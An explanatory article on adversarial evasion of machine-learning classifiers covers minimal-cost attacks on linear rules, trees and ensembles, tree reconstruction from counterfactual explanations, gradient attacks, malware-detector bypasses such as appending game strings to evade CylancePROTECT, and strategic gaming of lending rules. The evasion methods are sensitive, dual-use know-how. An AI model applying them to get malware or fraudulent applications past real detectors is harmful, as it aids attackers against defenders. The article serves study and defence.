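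The attack lowered every tree's accuracy by at least 60 percentage points, except for one tree in the credit data, which it did not affect. A tree that had classified 70% of people correctly would therefore have classified at most 10% correctly after the attack. Hsu and colleagues do not explain why the one tree was unaffected.

The drop is large partly because the penalty on leaves keeps the trees short. In the best tree, two leaves that share their final test must have different labels, because otherwise a single leaf could replace both and lower the penalty. Anyone who reaches one of these leaves can therefore get the other label with a single flip. From any other leaf, one flip may lead to more tests, and the result depends on the person's other features.

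These figures overstate what real applicants could do. The attack also turns approvals into refusals, which no applicant wants. It treats all flips alike, even those that would require a person to change their age or criminal record. When several yes/no features come from one number, a single flip can produce an impossible combination, such as more than three previous offences but not more than one.

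### Why ensembles are harder to attack exactly

An ensemble of trees still divides the space into boxes, but there may be far too many to list. Suppose three tests each have one vote, and the rule flags an input if at least two of them hold:

> x₁ above 3
>
> x₁ above 2.8
>
> x₂ above 3.5

All three tests hold for the input (5, 4), so the attacker has to break two. The test on x₂ needs the smallest change to break, 0.5, and the first test on x₁ needs the next smallest, 2. An attacker who breaks the tests in that order changes the input by 2.5 in l1 distance. Lowering x₁ to 2.8 breaks both tests on x₁ with a change of only 2.2, which is the minimum.

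The attacker who breaks the lowest-cost test first misses the best change because two tests share a feature, so breaking the harder one also breaks the easier one. The best change also depends on the cost function. Under an l2 cost, changing both features has a cost of 2.06, which is lower than that of reducing x₁ to 2.8.

In this example, the thresholds create six boxes (three intervals for x₁ times two for x₂), and the attacker can check them all. With 20 features and nine thresholds on each, there would be 10²⁰ boxes. A single tree with the same thresholds could have far fewer leaves, but an ensemble's total can differ from one box to the next.

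Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even finding an input with a given label, however much the input must change, is NP-complete for tree ensembles. They start from a list of statements such as "A or not B or C" and turn each into a tree with three tests. The tree outputs 1 if its statement is true, and minus the number of statements if it is false. With 13 statements, the trees' outputs add up to 13 if all the statements are true, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. Finding an input with a positive total therefore means finding values that make every statement true, which is the 3-SAT problem.

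They also gave an exact method that works well in many cases. It writes the attack as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example, let a be 1 if the attacker lowers x₁ to 3 or below, b be 1 if they lower it to 2.8 or below, and c be 1 if they lower x₂ to 3.5 or below. Otherwise, each is 0. The attacker's problem under an l1 cost is then

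> minimise 2a + 0.2b + 0.5c
>
> subject to b ≤ a and a + b + c ≥ 2

The condition b ≤ a means that x₁ can't be below 2.8 without being below 3. Without it, the solver would choose b and c without a, an impossible combination with a cost of 0.7. For full trees, the program also has a variable for each leaf, and further conditions ensure that each tree uses exactly one leaf, which must match the test results. The attacker can also add constraints between features, for example that an applicant lives in exactly one region. The same constraints would rule out the impossible people in the one-flip attacks.

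For large ensembles, the paper offers a faster search that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the total most. It aims to change few features but doesn't guarantee the minimum. It can fail on an OR rule when both conditions hold, because breaking either one alone leaves the output the same and the search has no basis for choosing which feature to change.

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared how easily models that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes can be evaded. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, compared with 1.5% for the linear classifiers. But on 100 images that every model had classified correctly, evading the tree ensembles took the smallest changes under every distance measure tested. The researchers computed the exact minimum change for the tree ensembles and the linear classifiers. For the neural network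 and one other model, they could only search for small changes, so the true minimums may be lower than reported.

### Glitches

Ensembles can also have isolated strips where a tiny change to the input reverses the decision and a slightly larger change in the same direction reverses it back. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls these glitches. In its example, a college rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the two outer inputs. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the magnitude here is 1/0.1 = 10.

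A linear rule can't have a glitch, because raising one feature always moves its weighted sum in the same direction. A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature with different effects. A single tree with two thresholds on the grade can reject, accept and reject again as the grade rises, although Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds must be in different trees.

A model trained to estimate whether a breast lump is malignant had a glitch. As one measure of irregularity in the cells' outlines rose slightly, the estimated risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. An attacker could exploit a glitch like this in a way no one would expect, since making an input look slightly more suspicious may get it past the classifier.

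Glitches seem to be common in models but rare near ordinary inputs. The researchers searched the whole input space of 15 models and found glitches in all of them. But when they searched around randomly chosen test inputs for ten of the models, they found only 177 glitches, compared with 5,440 cases in which some small change altered the label. Most small changes that evade a model therefore cross an ordinary decision boundary.

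Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four tests deep. In practice, a mixed-integer program based on Kantchelian and colleagues' method found a first glitch in 14 of the 15 models within about seven minutes. The search for the largest glitch took longer and reached the 5,000-second limit on five models. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this.

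### Copying a tree from its explanations

An attacker who can't see the trees may be able to reconstruct them from counterfactual explanations. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* describes the Tree Reconstruction Attack. The attack queries the model for the label at the centre of a box in the input space and for the nearest input inside the box with a different label. If no such input exists, the whole box has one label. Otherwise, the attack splits the box at the counterfactual's value for each feature that changed, then repeats the process on the parts.

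Take the tree that flags an input if x₁ is above 3 and x₂ is above 1, and let both features range from 0 to 10. Five requests recover it exactly:

| Box | Centre | Label | Nearest input with the other label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | (5, 5) | flag | (3, 5) | split x₁ at 3 |
| x₁ at most 3 | (1.5, 5) | pass | none | leaf: pass |
| x₁ above 3 | (6.5, 5) | flag | (6.5, 1) | split x₂ at 1 |
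| x₁ above 3, x₂ at most 1 | (6.5, 0.5) | pass | none | leaf: pass |
| x₁ above 3, x₂ above 1 | (6.5, 5.5) | flag | none | leaf: flag |

Each explanation of a tree's decision reveals one threshold. Otto and colleagues showed that a single l2 counterfactual reveals the entire boundary of a linear rule, so a tree is harder to copy from explanations. The attacker can also stop early and use an approximate copy, in which each unexplored box has a provisional label.

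The number of requests depends on how many boxes the thresholds could create. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, the worst case is

> 2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (s_m + 1) − 1

where m is the number of features. An attacker who already knew the tree and only wanted to confirm it would need 2n + 1 requests, where n is the total number of thresholds. Three tests on three features take at most 15 requests, compared with a minimum of 7. With ten features and one threshold on each, the figures are 2,047 and 21. The paper proves that no method that works by splitting boxes can have a better worst-case ratio.

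The attack requires an explanation service that returns the exact nearest counterfactual and can restrict its search to a box the attacker chooses. A bank that explains only its decision on a submitted application does not let the attacker choose a box or make many attempts.

The method also works on random forests and boosted trees, because a single tree can represent any ensemble whose tests each compare one feature with a threshold. Once the attacker has that tree, they can find the smallest change to an input that evades the classifier by checking every leaf, without solving a mixed-integer program. For a large ensemble, though, the equivalent tree may have so many leaves that reconstructing it is impractical.

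## How do these attacks compare with gradient-based adversarial examples?

Attackers of neural networks usually follow the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a small change in each feature. A linear rule's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, so one gradient step can find the smallest change that evades the rule. A network's gradient varies between inputs, so following it can miss the smallest change.

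### One step along the signs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to each feature, then moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

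> change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

When a linear rule correctly flags an input, the loss rises as the weighted sum falls, so the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. With weights (2, −2, 4, 1), a gap of 10 and ε = 10/9, the change is (−1.11, +1.11, −1.11, −1.11), which is the l-infinity minimum given by the division formula.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. Changing every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

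With more than two labels, the single step can miss the minimum even if every score is linear. The gradient of the usual loss averages over all the rival labels, so its signs may not give the shortest path to the nearest boundary. Suppose two rivals each trail by 12 points, and the weight differences are (3, −1) for one and (1, 2) for the other. Their average is (2, 0.5), so the method raises both features. This closes the second rival's gap at 3 points per unit and takes 4 units. Raising feature 1 and lowering feature 2 would close the first rival's gap at 4 points per unit and take 3 units.

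According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues added a repeated version and a targeted version in 2016. The repeated version takes several steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every feature within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent, the best-known variant, usually starts from a random point within those limits. Repeating the step doesn't help against a linear rule with two labels because the gradient's signs never change, but against a network it lets the attacker correct the direction at each step.

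### Repeated projection onto a boundary

DeepFool looks for a short l2 change instead of the most harmful change within a fixed limit. At each step, the attacker replaces the classifier with a linear approximation that matches its score and gradient at the current point, then uses the l2 formula to find the shortest move to the approximate boundary. The attacker makes that move and repeats the process until the label changes. With several labels, the approximate boundaries form a polytope around the current point, and the attacker moves to its nearest face.

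On a linear rule the approximation is perfect, so the first step lands on the nearest point of the boundary. On a curved boundary, the steps can end somewhere else. Suppose a classifier flags an input if x₁ × x₂ is above 1, and the attacker starts from (4, 2):

| Step | Point | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 2) | 8 |
| 1 | (3.3, 0.6) | 1.98 |
| 2 | (3.25, 0.31) | 1.01 |
| 3 | (3.25, 0.31) | 1.00 |

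DeepFool's total change has a length of 1.85. The nearest point on the boundary, about (3.88, 0.26), is 1.75 away, so the change is 6% longer than necessary. A shortest path has to meet the boundary at a right angle, and this one doesn't. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds a step that turns the change towards a right angle with the boundary. Croce and Hein also pull each new point back towards the original input, restart the search and refine the final result. Each of these additions improved their attack.

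In the tests in *DeepFool*, the attack's changes to images were on average 3.5 to 25 times smaller in l2 norm than those of the fast gradient sign method, but took 4 to 10 times as long to compute. The comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method is designed for l-infinity, and because it used a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, which changed many of them more than necessary.

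### A gradient describes one polytope

Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same units stay positive, the whole network acts as a single linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern of positive units satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* describes such a network as a division of the input space into convex polytopes with one linear formula in each. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, although many of them never occur.

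Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give a small example with two units, which take a borrower's age and income in thousands of dollars:

> approval score = max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3)
>
> premium = max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 has an approval score of 0, since the sum inside the brackets is −1. A small rise in income leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is 0 and doesn't show whether more income would ever help. If the borrower's income rises steadily to $50,000 by age 30, the score starts to increase at about age 23. The premium falls to 0 at about age 27, where the line enters a third polytope.

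Real networks have far more linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces crossed by a straight line from a black image to each test image. The averages for three image-recognition networks ranged from about 2,600 to 14,000. A gradient describes the network exactly within the current piece but may be badly wrong in the next.

Decision trees are an extreme case. Each leaf gives the same output for every input in its box, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. For the earlier tree that flags an input if x₁ is above 3 and x₂ is above 1, the gradient at (5, 4) is (0, 0). The fast gradient sign method doesn't change this input, however large ε is, although lowering x₁ by 2 evades the tree. A developer who tested the tree only with gradient attacks could wrongly conclude that nobody can evade it.

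Andrej Karpathy warned against this conclusion in a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. An attacker who sees a model's scores can estimate slopes by changing the input, or can search at random, so he expected random forests to be vulnerable too, though he knew of no test. Kantchelian and colleagues soon tested this with exact attacks on tree ensembles. To estimate a slope on a tree, the attacker must make changes large enough to cross a threshold, because smaller ones leave the score unchanged.

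### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues first described how a change too small to notice can alter a neural network's label. They suggested that networks are so nonlinear that tiny pockets of wrongly labelled inputs exist almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear.

Their argument starts from a linear score with n features and weights of average magnitude m. If each feature moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score changes by ε × m × n. With 10,000 features, each with a weight of 1 and moved by 0.01, the score shifts by 100 if all the changes push it the same way. If each feature instead moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The aligned change has a hundred times the effect of the random one, although the two are the same size under all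 three distances.

A linear classifier with many features can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to evade. Goodfellow and colleagues extended this argument to neural networks because ReLU units and other popular designs behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes them easier to train. They also found that once a step along the signs of the gradient was large enough to change a label, larger steps usually kept the new label. This is more consistent with adversarial examples filling broad regions than tiny pockets.

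Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, for a linear rule with d features, random noise has to be longer than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d before it is likely to alter the label. With 10,000 features, their formula implies that noise has to be at least 30 times as long to change the label even 1% of the time.

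Fawzi and colleagues showed that the size of the adversarial change itself, which this ratio doesn't measure, depends on how far apart the classes are. If a linear rule makes no errors and both classes are equally common, the average l2 distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the two class averages. This is because the average distances on the two sides add up to the separation of the class averages measured perpendicular to the boundary, which can't exceed the straight-line distance between them. The limit is looser if the rule makes errors, but it applies whatever training method is used.

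Fawzi and colleagues give an example with four-pixel images. One class has a vertical bright line and the other a horizontal one, and the vertical images are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line, but it can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness. With a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel, a change of length 0.1 fools it. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71. Fawzi and colleagues therefore attribute this vulnerability to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task.

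### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity and many features are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. A shift in the classifier's score matters only relative to the gap it must cross, and that gap may also grow with the number of features. They enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. The l2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the images rose from 4.6 to 31, but it was spread over more pixels. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, and the altered digits looked much the same.

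They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier gave pixels in the left half weights near zero and pixels in the right half roughly equal weights. Moving an image to the boundary turned its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

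Their own explanation is that a boundary can tilt towards the data without affecting accuracy. Suppose one class has x₁ = 1 and the other has x₁ = −1, while x₂ is 0 for every example. The rule "flag if x₁ > 0" is perfect, and every example is 1 unit from its boundary. The rule "flag if x₁ + 10x₂ > 0" is also perfect, but every example is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, units from its boundary. An attacker can cross this boundary by changing mostly x₂, a feature that never varied in the training data.

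The same thing can happen if the data vary only slightly in the direction of the tilt. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in that direction was a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the labels.

Tilting can result from overfitting, when a classifier fits chance patterns in its training data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. A classifier that was allowed some training errors had weights within 3 degrees of the line joining the class averages. One that had to label every training image correctly had weights 87 degrees from that line, and barely visible changes fooled it. They suspected that a nonlinear version of this tilting explains adversarial examples in deep networks, but did not test it.

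### What later tests settled

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity argument on networks by following the straight line from an image to its altered version. The line crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear there. For normally trained networks, it typically crossed more pieces than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient at the original image was also a poor guide to the gradients further along the line, with an average error of more than 250%.

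This shows that an image and its altered version do not usually share one linear piece. The arithmetic for linear rules still holds. The sign method also still fools networks, possibly because the gradient can give the wrong size for many slopes but the right sign for enough of them.

The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. These networks were therefore both more linear and more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether the greater linearity causes the robustness.

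The direction of the weights matters as well as their size, as Tanay and Griffin argued. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* proves a related result for the linear formula around a training input. If the constant term can't be too large relative to the weights, the boundary is farthest from the input when the weights point in the input's direction.

### The attacks side by side

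| Attack | What it finds | Features it changes | What the attacker needs | Cost of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division formula on a linear rule | exact minimum | one for l1, all with non-zero weights for l2 and l-infinity | the weights, or queries that reveal them | one division |
| Leaf search on a tree | exact minimum | at most those on the path to one leaf | the tree, or explanations that reveal it | one distance per leaf |
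| Mixed-integer program on a tree ensemble | exact minimum, if the solver finishes | depends on the cost function | all the trees | NP-hard |
| Fast gradient sign method on a network, once or repeated | a harmful change within a limit | nearly all | gradients, or a substitute model | exponential time with exact methods that cover all inputs |
| DeepFool on a network | a short change, not always the shortest | nearly all for l2 | gradients | the same as above |

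The last column matters most to a defender. The distance from an input to the nearest passing leaf proves that no smaller change will evade the tree, while a failed search for an adversarial example doesn't prove that a network is robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that faster methods for networks exist but are less precise. Their own method is exact and fast because it examines only a single line, so it can't certify all the directions around an input.

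Hiding a model's internals from attackers protects some networks better than it protects linear rules. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the strongest black-box attack it tested succeeded 79.04% of the time against a network without adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, but only 16.06% against a network with it. If a linear rule has continuous features, an attacker can use membership queries to learn its relative weights, however the owner trained it.

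An attacker without access to the target model can also build an adversarial example against another model and use it on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this often works. They fooled a group of twelve networks on 91.1% of images when they targeted the whole group, and on 87.9% when they targeted only one member. They suggested that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar weights. When a network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

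A change spread over many features tends to transfer better between linear rules, because it depends less on any one weight. Suppose a second rule has the weights (3, −3, 0, 2), so it ignores feature 3. The l-infinity change from the running example lowered the first rule's sum by 10 and lowers this one's by 8.9. The l1 change lowers only feature 3, so it has no effect on the second rule. A disguise that stops exactly at one tree's threshold can also fail against another tree with a slightly lower threshold.

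### Are interpretable models harder to fool?

Older experiments on handwritten digits give conflicting results on whether linear classifiers are easier to fool than nonlinear ones. Fawzi and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell fours from fives. Fooling the linear one took a change of length 0.08 on average, compared with 0.32 for the most robust nonlinear one, which also made fewer errors. The 0.32 may be too high, because the search could have missed smaller changes. For comparison, the average distance to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. In the comparison by Kantchelian and colleagues, however, the linear classifiers were harder to evade than the tree ensembles.

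More recent studies often look at networks with an interpretable stage. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) compares five versions of a network that rates the emotions in film music. The interpretable version estimates seven musical concepts, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then computes each emotion rating as a weighted sum of those estimates. One black-box version also has a seven-unit stage, but its units have no assigned meaning.

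| Version | Correlation with human ratings | Average error before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Black box with a seven-unit stage | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Concept-based | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Black box with a seven-unit stage, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The ratings run from 0 to 1. Hoedt and colleagues trained each version ten times and attacked all of them with the repeated sign method, using up to 1,000 steps and changing each feature by at most 0.001. They plot the rise in error but don't give figures. Error rose most for the two ordinary black boxes. The concept-based version differed from both by a wide statistical margin (t = 13.04 and 12.10) and did about as well as the adversarially trained versions.

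The result is promising, but it does not show that interpretability alone made the model more robust. The concept-based version learned its concepts from 5,000 music excerpts, whereas the black boxes trained on a set of only 360, so the extra data may account for some of the robustness. The statistical margin is also probably overstated, because the test set had about 36 excerpts and the statistical test appears to count each one ten times, once per training run.

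Smaller steps might also have found more harmful changes. Each step was 0.002, twice the limit, so every step pushed each feature with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range, and the search could not stop in between. Hoedt and colleagues point out that they tested only one interpretable model on one task. In that model, a deep network turns the sound into concepts, and only the last stage is a readable linear rule.

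*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also reports that image classifiers that were easier to attack scored lower on interpretability. But one of its measures of interpretability is the size of the change needed to fool the model, so part of this agreement follows from how interpretability was measured.

The one-flip attacks by Hsu and colleagues suggest the opposite, since they made nearly all of the short decision trees misclassify most people. They show that a classifier can be fully readable and still very easy to fool, but not that an opaque model would have done better.

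Robustness may make models easier to interpret, rather than interpretability making them more robust. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, its error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret. Comparing only finished models can't show which property led to the other.

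## When is a changed input a disguise and when is it a real change?

The minimal adversarial cost measures the distance between two lists of numbers. But an attacker has to submit a real input, such as a program that runs or a loan application that adds up, and the nearest list that the classifier accepts may not correspond to one. It may also describe an input that the classifier should accept. For example, if a spammer rewrites an advertisement as a birthday greeting, the message is no longer spam and delivering it is correct.

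### From features back to a working program

A malware detector turns a program into features, for example by counting short sequences of bytes. This calculation can't be reversed, so an attacker who has found a list of features that would evade the detector still has to write a program that produces them. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), this problem usually prevents attackers from applying gradient attacks directly to real programs.

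Adding even a single byte sequence to a program can break it or change what it does, depending on where the sequence goes. For this reason, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) treats a program that evades a classifier as an immediate threat, but not a list of features that does.

Edits also have side effects. For the linear rule with weights (2, −2, 4, 1) and an input with a gap of 10, the l1 attacker wants to lower feature 3 by 2.5. If each one-unit decrease in feature 3 also raises feature 1 by one, each edit lowers the sum by 2 instead of 4, and the attacker needs five edits.

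Attackers can get around the problem by choosing real edits that move the features roughly in the direction of the gradient, or by editing the program at random, keeping the variants that do best and repeating. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that attacks on the programs themselves represent the threat more accurately than attacks on features. But the difference may be small for some detectors. *PAD* (2023) reports that in preliminary tests on Android malware, side effects did not make attacks much less effective.

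An attacker can also avoid most of the difficulty by changing only parts of the file that the program never uses. In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber appended text strings from a video game file to 384 malicious programs. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on machine learning, missed almost 90% of them, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game*. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the attack's success rate at about 85% and noted that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate, because the attacker would not have to rewrite the malware.

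Cylance used an ensemble, but the bypass works like the good-word attacks on linear spam filters. The added text changes the features and leaves the harmful part intact. For a detector with this weakness, a cost function that weights every feature equally is misleading, because an attacker can change some features with almost no effort by appending text. The detector is safe only if changing those features together can't get a harmful input classified as benign.

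### Features that have to agree

Loan applications and payment records are easier to produce than programs, but their fields have to be consistent. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, gives several examples. A transaction amount must be positive. If a record uses one yes/no feature for each category, exactly one of those features must be "yes". Some loan fields must match values calculated from other fields.

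Attacks designed for images ignore these constraints. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes a test of one such attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, on records of network traffic. One feature was a code for the state of the connection, and the attack gave it values as high as 247,739, which match no state. A version of the attack that enforced the constraints produced only valid codes and took little extra time.

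For a linear rule, the effect of a link between features can be calculated exactly. Let the input be (3, 1, 4, 10), with the same weights as before and a threshold of 20, so the gap is again 10. Suppose feature 3 is the total of features 1 and 2. The l1 attacker can no longer lower feature 3 alone, because it would no longer equal that total. The smallest valid change that closes the gap lowers features 1 and 3 by 1.67 each, a total change of 3.33.

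| Cost function | Minimal cost if features are independent | Minimal cost if feature 3 is a total |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| l2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| l-infinity | 1.11 | 1.43 |

The division formula still works after one adjustment. Any valid change δ satisfies δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ = 0, or n · δ = 0 with n = (1, 1, −1, 0). Adding a multiple of n to the weights therefore makes no difference to how the sum responds to valid changes. The weights (3, −1, 3, 1) are equivalent to (2, −2, 4, 1) on these records, and their largest entry is 3, which gives 10/3. In general,

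> minimal cost = gap ÷ the smallest value of ‖w − μn‖_q over all numbers μ

As with other limits on the attacker, a certificate that ignores links stays valid.

Recent attacks on neural networks that classify such records show that consistent disguises often exist. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes two common approaches. One adapts the repeated gradient attack to account for the constraints. The other searches for records that change the label, stay close to the original and incur few penalties for broken constraints.

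*CaFA* (2025) presents an attack that works when nobody has written the constraints down. It infers them from existing records, changes a record to fool the network, and then repairs any violations, if necessary with a solver that finds values meeting a list of logical conditions. In tests on three datasets, it produced valid disguises more often than three earlier attacks did, and with less effort by the attacker. It can underestimate the danger if it mistakes a chance pattern in the data for a constraint, because it then rules out disguises that would work. It can also overestimate the danger by missing a real constraint and accepting records that would fail.

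*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar result for credit scoring, where the fields must satisfy six arithmetic relationships. A new attack fooled the network as effectively as the best earlier ones and came much closer to satisfying those relationships. That may not be enough, since a lender's software can reject an application whose figures are off by a dollar.

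### Changes that leave the truth alone

A valid changed record is a disguise only if its correct label stays the same. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) work out how much this matters for linear rules. They assume that the correct label also depends on a weighted sum of the features, called the true score. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's label without changing the true score.

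Suppose an applicant is a bad risk exactly when x₁ is 0 or more, whatever the value of x₂. The lender's rule uses x₂ anyway, with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 0. An applicant at (1, 2) is a bad risk and has a gap of 2. The weights have an l2 norm of 1, so the smallest change that passes the rule has a length of 2 and moves the applicant to (−0.6, 0.8). But x₁ is now negative, so the applicant has become a good risk and the lender is right to approve the loan.

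A consistent attacker can change only x₂. Each unit lowers the sum by 0.6, so the change must be 2/0.6, or about 3.33.

| What must stay the same | Best change | l2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1.6, −1.2) | 2 |
| the true label | (−1, −2) | 2.24 |
| the true score | (0, −3.33) | 3.33 |

Only the middle row matters to a lender who just wants to avoid bad risks. This attacker can lower x₁ to 0 without becoming a good risk, then use x₂ to make the rest of the change needed to fool the classifier. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that their measure is stricter than the middle row's, so it understates how many inputs an attacker can disguise, while the usual measure overstates it.

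Their formula for the cost of a consistent attack has the same form as the one for linked features, with the true weights in place of n. Under an l2 cost, the divisor is the length of the component of the rule's weights perpendicular to the true weights, which is 0.6 here. If the inputs are Gaussian and the true labels are noiseless, a consistent attacker with a given budget causes exactly as many errors against this rule as an unrestricted attacker with 60% of that budget.

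No consistent attack could succeed against a rule whose weights pointed in exactly the true direction. But in the model that Vilucchio and colleagues study, even the best possible estimate of that direction from a limited number of training examples is slightly off. More examples per feature reduce the error but never remove it. If the true weights are sparse or can take only certain values, though, enough data may reveal them exactly.

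When a rule has many features, a small change can exploit this misalignment. In one calculation, a consistent l2 change of about 1/√d was enough to flip half the labels, where d is the number of features and a typical input has a length of about 1. With 10,000 features, that is about 1% of the input's length. Linear rules with many features are therefore weak even when real changes are not counted as attacks.

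A lender can't compute the figure of 3.33 for its own rule, because it doesn't know the true weights. The ordinary distance of 2 is still a lower bound.

### Gaming a published rule

Vilucchio and colleagues treat the true label as a fixed function of the features. This assumption fails when a feature predicts the label without causing it. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that parents could then buy an attic full of unread books, which would change the feature without changing the child.

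Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and may change their input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes their input only if the minimal adversarial cost is below 2. The Jury wants the final label to match the original input's true label.

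If the Jury knows the costs, it can allow for the changes in advance. Suppose the children who will do well are those whose homes already have at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with more than 60 will buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 139, families with at least 100 will buy any they still need, but those with 99 or fewer would have to spend 2 or more, so they won't. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but some of their families have to buy up to 39 useless books.

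Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible rule when costs are separable, meaning that each input has a value and a change costs the difference between the two values, or nothing if the difference is negative. The cost of buying books is separable, but l2 distance is not. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule's accuracy closely is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no method can always find even a locally optimal rule in polynomial time, unless a whole class of local-search problems can also be solved in polynomial time.

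In this game, every change counts as gaming, since the Jury compares its decision with the truth about the original input. Real applicants can also improve. The refused borrower from the earlier examples needed to cut debt by 20. The borrower could pay it off out of earnings, which would reduce the risk of default, or have a relative take over the loan on paper while the borrower keeps making the payments. Both produce the same application, so the lender can't distinguish them by any measure of distance between features and has to know how the debt fell.

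A rule-maker can try to use only features that cause the outcome. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn something useful. But they note in a later version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), that this restriction can make predictions worse. For example, a school that ignores books to keep parents from buying them to influence its decision loses a good predictor.

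Gaming can also help a lender identify the people it wants to approve, if those people find a behaviour easier to change than others do.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested rules of this kind on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, and some have learned to exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app paid weekly rewards instead. The figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

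The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour is to change. In some weeks, the app paid people for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square:

> cost = ½ × c × (change)²

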